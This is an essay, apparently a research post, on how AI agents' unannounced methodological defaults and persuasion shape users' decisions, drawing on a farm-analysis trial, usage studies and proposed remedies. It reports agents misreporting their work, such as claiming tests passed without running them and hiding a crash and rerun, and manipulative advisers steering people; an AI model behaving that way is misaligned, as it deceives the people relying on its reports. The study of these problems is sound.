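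Measuring productivity by yield per hectare assumes that land is the scarce resource, while using yield per unit of cost assumes that money is. Suppose the advisers persuade a farm to buy more fertiliser, and its harvest grows by 6% while its costs grow by 8%. The programme has raised productivity by 6% on the first measure and lowered it by about 2% on the second. A cooperative that wants more food and one that wants its members to stay solvent could reasonably disagree about whether this farm is better off.

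The weighting determines how much each farm's results count. Suppose one large farm grows 90% of the crop and gains 1% from the programme, while nine small farms grow the rest and gain 10% each. The average gain is 9.1% if every farm counts equally and 1.9% if farms count by production. The analysts' threshold for a worthwhile improvement was a productivity gain of 3–4%, so in this example the weighting alone would decide the recommendation.

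Which farms to assess depends partly on what the cooperative wants to know. Assessing the enrolled farms shows what the programme did for members who joined. Assessing the full membership is more useful for deciding whether to expand the programme to everyone else. But somebody still has to judge whether a programme that helps only some members is worth keeping.

The comparison method is the least value-laden of the four. A levels adjustment compares the harvests of enrolled and other farms, correcting for recorded differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's harvest changed. If enrolled farms went from 100 tonnes to 110 and the others from 90 to 97, the estimated effect of the programme is 3 tonnes. Either method can give a misleading estimate if its assumptions are false, whatever the cooperative's priorities.

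### How far the analysts followed

Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. They would have agreed with a randomly chosen side about half the time, so the agent did not cause all of those choices. Its influence is clearer from the share of analysts who chose a given option, which was on average 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured that option than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%).

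The analysts followed the agent most often on the measure and the weighting, where the value judgment is clearest. But the difference from the other decisions is only about five people, so it may be due to chance.

Analysts who had stated a view before hearing the agent's switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. These percentages probably rest on a few dozen decisions, since Cornelißen reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of all decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

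The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives p-values for the effect on the recommendation as a whole, which included the option of prolonging the programme. They were 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics, and 0.037 without the adjustment. Both come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above 0.05. Whether the effect is statistically significant therefore depends on the researchers' choices of method.

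By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate, and an agent that can steer the weighting has less need to argue about the recommendation. In a supplementary analysis, the agent's four randomly assigned positions on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. Based on the shares above, always guessing "don't expand" would have been right about 55% of the time. Part of the 82% may be overfitting, because there were 16 combinations of positions and only 50 analysts.

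### Whether the analysts noticed

After the task, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments in their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it looks, because people explaining why yield per hectare is a good measure normally give the reason without saying where they heard it.

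Other results are harder to explain that way. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's positions came from its instructions. In a final questionnaire, 52% of respondents rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as those who said it played the larger role. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the others. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

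The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences so that they could measure the effect, and ordinary agents may push less. The trial covered one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the field, and almost a third had no more than two years' professional experience of analysis. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a harvest. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. The late registration can hardly explain a gap between 50% and 86%, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result on the recommendation.

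Agents also have preferences without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, which fits the clustering of choices in the finance studies. Because the trial assigned positions by coin flip, its agent pushed different analysts in different directions, whereas an ordinary agent would push nearly all of them the same way, though perhaps more gently. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the researchers worry that preferences nobody chose could shape important policies and the direction of research.

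### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

TecnoAndroid points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not the same as giving up one's autonomy. Both options were defensible, and the agent was honest about the data. An analyst with no strong view about farm productivity has no obvious reason to reject a good argument for using yield per hectare. When people are close to indifferent, a slight push can have a large effect, so the 86% may reflect the analysts' weak preferences more than the agent's persuasiveness.

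This is a good defence of each analyst, but it is less reassuring about the analyses. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have accepted an equally sound argument for yield per unit of cost. Cornelißen reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. This perhaps doesn't matter much for the comparison method, since analysts can run both methods and see whether the answer changes. For the weighting, the agent left out the argument about whether small farms should count as much as large ones. That is for the cooperative to decide, and neither the analyst nor the agent can settle it by knowing more statistics.

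The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent in general. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes 11 further participants who chose to work without one. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. The gap in errors is too wide to be luck. But because these 11 chose to work alone and had less experience on average, the comparison cannot show how many errors the agent prevented. If it prevented many, telling people to work without agents would be a poor remedy.

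Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest making decision points visible during the work and stating assumptions explicitly. An agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view first. Organisations could decide which choices need a person's independent judgment and set aside time for it. They add that an expert's signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgment. Every analyst in the main group used an agent that took sides, so the trial cannot show how well any of these suggestions works.

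Addy Osmani, an engineer on the Claude Code team, asks the agent to list the choices and assumptions it made, including default values, according to Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences*. He reserves such checks for serious work, and he let an AI choose among three equally rated hotels without one.

### Trials in which one option was worse

Harm is easier to measure when the agent recommends something bad. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral adviser or to one of two manipulative advisers with hidden incentives. The participants made financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The manipulative advisers influenced the participants' decisions.

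Those advisers tried to steer people towards harmful outcomes, so participants who resisted them were better off. In the farm trial, an analyst could check every step and find no mistake. The two experiments therefore show that people can fail to reject bad advice they had some chance of recognising, and can also accept reasonable advice without considering the alternative. A silent default resembles the second case when it is harmless on average, and the first when it badly suits the particular user.

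Other experiments have used questions with known answers. In *The Illusion of Choice*, people made decisions with a system that retrieves documents and uses them to answer questions. The researchers planted false sources and told the system to reframe what it found. This lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on their own by up to 28 points. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to mislead intuition. Clubic reports that people with an AI assistant scored 25 points higher than people without one when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

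The option to say "I don't know" may not protect people from wrong AI suggestions. In five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, 3,132 participants faced hard questions and always had that option. TecnoAndroid reports that deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them far less willing to use it. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely helped.

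People sometimes resist. t3n's *Mensch oder KI* describes a study of a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who received an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release arrested people without cash bail. The judge went against them in just over 30% of cases. The study covered only one judge, and the circumstances may have made resistance easier, because each recommendation arrived as a separate item on a question the judge knew was his or hers to decide. An agent's choice of weighting, by contrast, is part of the work, and the analyst may not think of it as a decision.

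### Why people keep an option they did not choose

Cornelißen attributes the farm result to anchoring, in which people's later judgments shift towards the first number or proposal they hear. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. Expertise gives limited protection. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the list prices of houses before estate agents judged them. The estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, relied on the false prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment. The analysts who repeated the AI agent's arguments as their own behaved much like these estate agents.

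Anchoring explains why people adjust too little from a number they have seen. A default can influence people even without anchoring, because keeping it takes no effort. In a 2001 study, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many of them kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

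Both explanations could apply to an agent's work. Changing the threshold of a working filter takes effort, and the user may assume that a capable agent had a reason for choosing that threshold. This assumption can be wrong, because the agent may have just accepted the library's default.

Agents are themselves easily influenced in this way. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the researchers tested the effect of making one option the default, suggesting it, or highlighting it. If agents respond to library defaults as they did to nudges in the game, a weak convention could pass from the library through the agent to the user without anyone judging whether it fits.

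### What a trial of silent defaults would need

The farm agent told analysts that there was a decision and which side it favoured. Users given a silent default are told neither, so they face no pressure from an argument, but they also have no chance to disagree unless they notice the default. If one user in five noticed it and half of those changed it, 90% would end up with the default without anyone having persuaded them. That is slightly more than the 86% who followed the farm agent.

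No trial described here measured those two rates. To do so, researchers could have an agent build the filter for dangerous requests and set its threshold to 0.5 or 0.05 by coin flip. For one group, the agent would mention the threshold only if asked, and would answer truthfully. For a second group, it would add one sentence stating the threshold and the assumption about the two errors behind it. For a third, it would argue for the threshold, as the farm agent did. Comparing the first two groups would show how much disclosure helps, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of persuasion.

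The participants would need a client with clear priorities. Otherwise, those who kept the threshold at 0.5 might simply have had no objection to it. The researchers could tell participants that one dangerous answer might close the client's company, but that customers readily forgive a refusal. Participants would then know which error matters more without any mention of a threshold, and the researchers could count how many delivered a filter that plainly did not suit the client.

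Noticing is harder to measure than choosing, because a question such as "Did you see that the threshold was 0.5?" reveals the answer, much as Zhang and Coston's follow-up question pointed older models towards the problem. A better trial would record whether participants ask about the threshold or change it, and afterwards have them list any choices the client might have wanted to make differently. The task should also include some harmless defaults, such as the format of an ID number, because someone who lists every default has not shown that they can recognise the important one.

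Such a trial would have to be larger than the farm experiment. If 20% of people noticed the threshold without disclosure and 40% with it, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with three groups would need about 240 participants.

The defaults should also resemble ones that agents use in practice. Caldwell, in *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, observed that agents may choose statistical methods according to the programming language or the available libraries instead of the research question. Researchers could therefore vary only the software available to the agent. The agent would then use its own defaults, with no hidden instruction to favour either side.

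## Records of agents in everyday use

Researchers decide which choices an agent will face in trials like the one with the farming cooperative, while usage records show what happens when people bring their own work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which programming language to use.

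On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

### Why thresholds go to the agent

Asking for a filter for dangerous requests is a planning decision. Setting the threshold is part of execution because it comes up later, in the code that turns scores into refusals, so Claude will usually do it. Choosing the metric can be part of either planning or execution. A user who asks for a filter that catches nine in ten dangerous requests has chosen a metric by defining what counts as done, while one who only asks for a good filter has left that choice to the agent.

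The figures may miss silent defaults altogether, because a model listing the meaningful decisions would probably leave out a threshold that the code never states. The figures also don't separate value-laden choices from other choices, so a file name may count as much as a loss weighting. Most people are surely glad to leave file names to an agent, so Claude's 80% share of execution decisions is not worrying in itself.

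But a choice that sounds purely technical can change the answer. Caldwell's observation that an agent's methods can depend on the programming language comes from tests at the British foundation Nesta, which had Claude repeat analyses its staff had already done. In one analysis, which looked at the effects of a survey's features, every run in R reported effects for individuals, while in Python the agent reported effects for the population as a whole.

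The two kinds of estimate can differ a lot. Suppose that half of the people in a survey have a 10% chance of saying yes and the other half have a 90% chance, and that a new wording triples everyone's odds. Their chances rise to 25% and 96%. The overall share of yes answers rises from 50% to 61%, which increases the odds by only about half. Both estimates are correct, and which one is useful depends on whether the client cares about a typical person or the whole population. A client who picked Python because the office uses it won't know that this choice also determined which estimate they got.

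Claude did very well when Nesta's staff had made such choices in advance. When they told it to build a classifier that maximised F1, a metric that combines precision with the share of cases caught, it beat the human benchmark in every run. It did badly when it had to notice a problem itself. In one set of official spreadsheets, the reporting method changed partway through. No runs produced a comparable series when the request included only a general mention of such changes, about 20% did when it included the year, and all did when it included an exact description of the change.

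In another reanalysis, modelling choices moved the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but no run reached that conclusion. Caldwell writes that agents often make "invisible and confident decisions". Many of these were mistakes, which a better analyst could have corrected without knowing the client's values. The results looked similar with Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Fable 5.

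### How often agents ask and users interrupt

An agent that makes most of the execution decisions could still ask its user about the important ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

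This is the most encouraging evidence in the usage records because it suggests that Claude often raises choices of method. However, Claude also classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the approaches offered favoured different people or just used different software libraries.

Public data are less encouraging. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which the researchers describe as much lower than Anthropic's figure. Users interrupted it more often than it asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

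The two studies may differ because programmers who share their sessions are unusual, or because the researchers identified questions differently. Anthropic also sells the product it measured, and outsiders can't check its figures against the private transcripts. I expect the true rate to vary considerably between groups of users, and neither study establishes the rate for people who analyse data.

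Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

Users are unlikely to notice a default threshold through either habit. When they approve the command that trains the filter, they also approve whatever threshold is in the code, and if they watch for trouble, they will see a program that runs normally. Ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some users like having a model decide for them, and these users have even less reason to step in.

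Baumann and colleagues found that programmers in the public data corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes of such objections in 20,574 sessions, including some from the same collection. In about 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those misreadings, the request had left an important gap and the agent had filled it with a plausible guess. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and got endless scrolling.

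This method relies on developers' complaints, so it can find a visible problem such as endless scrolling but not a silent default that works as designed. Tang and colleagues also deliberately left values out of their analysis, because chat logs cannot reliably show what a developer values. Logs are good evidence of questions and actions, but they rarely show whether the choice behind an action was about values.

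### What the agent's final report leaves out

Many users learn what an agent did from the summary it writes at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the automatic record of the agent's actions in 5,851 sessions from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

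Summaries inevitably omit some actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims, and few people would want to read about every file the agent opened. For silent defaults, the more serious problem is that even a complete list of actions could leave them out. For example, the list could include "Wrote the code for the filter" without stating the threshold the code applies.

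Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries resemble the agent's plan more than its actions. They converted the plan, the actions and the summary into sequences made up of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They calculated how much of the summary matched each of the other two sequences in order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file, edits it twice and stops. If its summary mentions reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and only two match the actions.

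The agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps on average. When they followed the plan, their summaries tended to match the record better, and the further they departed from the plan, the more their summaries resembled it. Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself, because a session with few types of action will match both the plan and the summary poorly. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, record and summary barely changed the result, but it does not remove the effect of how varied the actions were.

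The study could not establish how many claims in the summaries were false. A model checked the claims against the record, but when a person checked 99 of them, the two agreed only 56% of the time, and the model was much more lenient towards the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall estimate. In one clear case, an agent reported that all tests passed in a session where it had run none.

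*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) made a similar comparison in medicine, where a published study supplied reference answers. It describes 27 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with data on treatment for an eye disease, 18 of which involved an analysis. In one of those 18, the program crashed, and the summary gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash or the rerun. Rerunning a program after a crash is normal, but a reader who doesn't know about the rerun cannot ask whether the analysis changed, or whether somebody repeated it because the first answer was unwelcome.

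The study also contains a choice closer to a silent default. In seven of the nine runs in which Claude wrote its own analysis plan, one cohort contained 5,794 eyes instead of the 5,978 in the published study. The paper attributes the gap to a strict inequality, which excludes cases exactly at a limit and differs from the inclusive version by one character of code. Leaving out the 184 eyes hardly changed the median times to recovery or decline, so it would have done little harm here. But where a limit decides who gets treatment, the choice between "below 70" and "70 or below" can be value-laden.

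When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, all but one of the completed runs got the size of this cohort right. The paper's results table lists the exception at 5,809. But Claude often included the number of injections in its statistical model, although the plan excluded this variable and explained why. A user who had approved the plan would have had to read the model's formula to discover that the variable had been included.

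### Agents in the social sciences

Choices like these have wider effects when the analysis informs policy. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, in which 20% used coding agents more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Of those who used coding agents, 97% had AI write code for data analysis.

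Claude Code was by far the most common agent, reported by 86% of agent users, so many colleagues in the same field may rely on the same defaults. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The researchers with the most experience questioning methods may therefore be less likely than their junior colleagues to see how agents choose them.

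Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered Claude accounts, so the 20% figure probably overstated use among social scientists at the time. The figure may be too low now, since agents have improved and spread. The survey also shows only that agents write analysis code, and it would count a researcher as a user even if they dictated every method to the agent.

### Research agendas and research methods

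Agents do not seem to have taken over the largest decisions about research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed the agents inside four frontier AI companies in a May 2026 report. According to Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But the report covered February and March, and the agents' working hours at Anthropic have since grown several-fold.

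The finding fits the division of labour in Claude Code, since setting an agenda is planning. But an agenda such as "find out whether this training method reduces deception" does not specify how to measure deception or how large a reduction counts as success. Whoever designs the experiment must decide both. Kanke notes that frontier companies report using agents to support a rapidly growing number of experiments.

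Kanke's own experiment shows how much can depend on the second question. Six models read recent papers about language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, each with a threshold that its result had to pass. Separate agents then carried them out. Four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 points and failed, although all three AI reviewers judged the evidence to support the hypothesis in all four cases.

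The models also differed in how strict they were. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the estimate to pass. With a threshold of 5 points, an estimate of 7 with an interval from 3 to 11 would fail the first test and pass the second. Among experiments that AI auditors judged sound, 25% of those from the two GPT models passed, compared with 52% from the two Claude models. Some of the gap is probably because the GPT models more often proposed experiments that were not obvious, and those passed less often.

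Deciding how strong a result has to be means answering Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough. These agents stated their thresholds in advance, so a manager who read the proposals could have changed them. But a manager who saw only which experiments had passed would be relying on a standard of evidence that depended on which model was chosen.

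## Tests and proposals for bringing the choice into the open

Kanke's agents stated their thresholds before they ran anything, so a manager had a chance to object. An agent could give its user the same chance in at least four ways. The table applies them to the filter for dangerous requests.

| Remedy | What the agent does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Asks how many wrongful refusals the client would accept to prevent one miss | Interrupts the client, who may have no answer |
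| Proceed and disclose | Uses 0.5 and explains what that assumes | The client has to read and understand a note |
| Report alternatives | Shows the errors at several thresholds | More computing and more results to read |
| Assign the decision | Leaves the threshold blank until a named person fills it in | Delay, and somebody has to take responsibility |

### Asking first

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents gain from asking questions in *LHAW*. They took long tasks that agents could at least partly complete and had a model delete one or two pieces of information from each, such as where to find a file or what makes someone a "top" customer. Agents attempted the resulting 285 tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows results for three models on two kinds of task. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

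| | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: solved without and with asking | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repair: solved without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

These models had solved 87% to 100% of the tool-use tasks when requests were complete, so asking recovered roughly half of what they lost when requests were incomplete. Asking also helped when the missing information was a constraint, such as a threshold. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on those tool-use tasks from 37% to 78%. But Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever asked on coding tasks, and the filter is a coding task.

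I doubt that these gains carry over to silent defaults, because of how Pu and colleagues selected their tasks. They dropped cases where all the agents reached the same "wrong" result from a shortened request, if that result was a good answer to the request as worded. In their example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range and becomes a valid request for all users. If a request for a filter left out how bad each kind of error would be, it would probably be dropped too, since every agent might build a working filter with a threshold of 0.5.

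Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to that time, but they varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When told that the user was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added less than half as much progress per question as the first 124.

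In the busy condition, the instructions told the agent to interrupt only if going ahead would cause a factual failure, and otherwise to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. An agent that followed these instructions would never ask about the filter's threshold, because a threshold of 0.5 causes no factual failure.

A better rule for when to ask would consider what is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that the client considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For that client, the filter at 0.5 does as much harm per 10,000 requests as 4,530 wrongful refusals (30 + 90 × 50), and the filter at 0.05 does as much as 1,758 (858 + 18 × 50). Asking would avoid the difference of 2,772 one time in ten, so on average it would prevent as much harm as about 277 wrongful refusals. That benefit easily justifies taking a minute of the client's time, but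 the benefit of asking about the format of an ID number would not.

The client may not be able to answer, though. The simulated user always knew the missing information because it had the original request, but few people have in mind how many times worse one kind of error is than another. Agents also ask poor questions. A model that reviewed GPT-5.2's questions found quality problems in 97% of the attempts that included questions, and the most common problem across all models was combining several questions into one.

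The agent could instead show the client how many errors of each kind the two filters make, since the client can choose between them without knowing statistics. The agent can only offer this choice after training the classifier, so the start is probably not the best time to ask about a threshold. It doesn't need an answer to do any of the work that comes before setting the threshold.

### Proceeding and disclosing

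A useful note includes the choice, the option the agent took, an alternative and what the alternative would change. For the filter, the agent could write that using a threshold of 0.5 means weighting the two errors equally, and that lowering it to 0.05 would miss 72 fewer dangerous requests but refuse 828 more harmless ones. The note should appear both beside the threshold in the code and in the final message, since colleagues often receive one without the other.

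Anyone can check the figures in such a note by running the filter at both thresholds. Newer models in Zhang and Coston's experiment rarely misdescribed their code, but one agent in the public session data reported passing tests it had never run. Agents mention few of their actions in their summaries, so omission seems to be a more common problem than inaccuracy.

I know of no trial that measured whether users read notes of this kind, but there is some indirect evidence from medicine. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) cites research on radiologists who used software to screen mammograms. The radiologists looked closely at images the software marked as cancer and caught many of its false positives. They rarely looked hard at images it marked as normal, so they missed nearly all of its false negatives. Mulligan found a similar pattern among lawyers who used software to sort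 documents.

The wording of a note may therefore matter a lot. "I used standard settings" implies that everything is normal, while "I set this without knowing your priorities" encourages users to check the choice. Users would soon learn to skip the second sentence if an agent attached it to every default, so the agent should keep it for choices that would change many outcomes. The agent could also give the best argument for the option it did not take, as the farm trial paper suggested.

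Disclosure takes less effort than the other remedies, but it can come too late. If the agent has already put the filter into service, people will have had requests refused by the time anyone reads the note.

### Reporting the alternatives

An agent can also try several options and show how the results differ. Researchers do this systematically in a multiverse analysis, where they list the decisions in a project and the options for each, then examine every combination.

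Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, set out a multiverse for models that predict whether an American has public health coverage. The four design decisions are which racial groups to leave out of the data, whether the model may use race and sex, how to process income, and how complex the model should be. With nine racial categories, there are 511 ways to keep at least one group. The other three decisions have 32 combinations, giving 511 × 32 = 16,352 possible models. Four evaluation decisions, including which definition of fairness to apply, give 48 ways to judge each model, for a total of 784,896 combinations.

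Nobody would seriously defend most of those 511 options. But Simson and others found, in an earlier review of 280 experiments in fairness research, that even specialists commonly took shortcuts such as filtering out members of ethnic minorities. Laying out the options makes it obvious that filtering people out is a decision.

Reporting all 48 evaluations also makes cheating harder. A developer who wants an unfair model to look fair could otherwise try all 48 and report only the most flattering one. With the full results, readers will notice if the other 47 contradict it.

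Examining combinations of changes can reveal effects that changing one thing at a time would not. In the filter example, labelling the borderline requests "harmless" lowers the middle group's score from 0.08 to 0.04. The table shows how many requests the filter then refuses.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests labelled dangerous | 100 | 1,000 |
| Borderline requests labelled harmless | 100 | 100 |

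At the lower threshold, the labels determine what happens to 900 requests. But an agent that changed only the labels and kept the default threshold would find no difference, and might tell its user that the labels don't matter.

This table does not show which filter is right. Picking the cell with the highest accuracy would hide the choice again, in the metric. Simson and colleagues argue that people should decide such questions openly and that developers should not try to "optimize" them. They asked volunteers from around the world to make the decisions on a citizen-science website, then used the answers to rule out options that a wide majority found unacceptable. They report that the volunteers' choices could be better than common practice. They also cite research in which non-experts who built models often aimed for accuracy and overlooked other problems, so projects that use public input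 still need someone who knows the methods.

The amount of computing needed depends on which decision is being varied. Scoring one trained model in 48 ways, or at ten thresholds, takes almost no extra computing. Retraining it for every combination of data and labels may be practical for a small classifier but impractical for a large language model. Few readers would get through more than a page of alternatives. Like the m-value, a multiverse covers only the options that somebody thought to include.

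### Assigning the decision

The remedies so far leave the choice with whoever is using the agent. That may be fine for a filter on a company's own chatbot. But when a system affects people who never chose to deal with it, a particular person or body should make the decision and answer for it.

Mulligan and Bamberger make this argument about American public agencies, which often buy machine learning systems as if they were office equipment. The vendor then decides such things as whether to prefer false positives or false negatives. They cite a study that requested records about six programs from 42 agencies. Only one jurisdiction could provide the algorithm and details of its development.

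They recommend "contestable design", which means building systems so that staff can see the value-laden settings, understand them and change them. They say the software should require staff to engage with these settings during setup, instead of supplying defaults. Their examples include HunchLab, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. It lets each community choose the loss weighting, which in this case is how much more important it is to prevent a murder than a burglary.

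In the request filter, contestable design could be as simple as requiring someone to enter a threshold before the program will start. The risk is that a busy employee types 0.5 just to clear the error message. Mulligan and Bamberger address inattention by citing evidence that periodically handing an automated task back to people keeps them more alert. But they present their list of design features as a starting point for research, and they did not test whether agencies that used such a system made better decisions.

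The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, applies the same reasoning to risk scores in criminal justice. Its *Requirement 7* treats the threshold for detention as a policy choice that toolmakers should not settle alone. The organisation says policymakers should set the threshold with the aims of the justice system in mind, consult the people concerned and revisit it as new data come in. If a major aim is to reduce mass incarceration, for example, they should set thresholds that put fewer people in the higher-risk categories.

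Whoever is responsible for a decision also has to publish it, because assigning responsibility isn't enough. The First Step Act made the Attorney General responsible for PATTERN's risk categories, and the prison system still changed them without telling the public.

It is less obvious who should make the choice when agents do AI safety research. For example, a monitor might alert a person when another agent's work looks like sabotage. If the product team sets the alert threshold, its own engineers will have to investigate every false alarm, while people outside the company may suffer much of the harm from missed sabotage. I would give the decision to whoever has to answer for incidents, and let an outside evaluator see the threshold and the error rates behind it. The agent that builds the monitor is a poor candidate, especially if the monitor will watch copies of that agent's model.

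In an experiment on reducing deception, the person who will decide whether to use the technique is the natural one to choose how to measure deception and how large an improvement counts. That person should choose before the agents start, though the agents could still propose the measure and the threshold.

### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. A developer could write any of the four remedies into such a document, and OpenAI's Model Spec already includes versions of the first two. thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an early 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", but only as a guideline, the weakest type of default. OpenAI (2025) later added that a model acting as an agent should consider which of its actions are sensitive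 to assumptions about the user's goals.

The October 2026 version comes closer to addressing silent defaults. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may give weight to a priority the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case in which the model must propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit before booking a business trip. An agent could propose a ratio of misses to wrongful refusals in the same way.

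In these examples, though, something prompts the model to raise the issue, whereas a request for a filter contains no such cue. The job seeker has mentioned a priority, and anyone booking a trip knows that trips cost money. In another example, a model about to order pad thai finds an old email about the user's peanut allergy and asks whether to mention it.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and should not pursue the good of humanity on their own account, because the company would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for a model not to overrule its user, but it gives less guidance when the user has expressed no view, since whatever the model does will favour somebody. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about some of its defaults,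 found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made some changes where they disagreed.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working while finding a way to pose the question or making its choices clear and reversible. For the filter, Claude would use a threshold of 0.5, tell the user and make the number easy to change.

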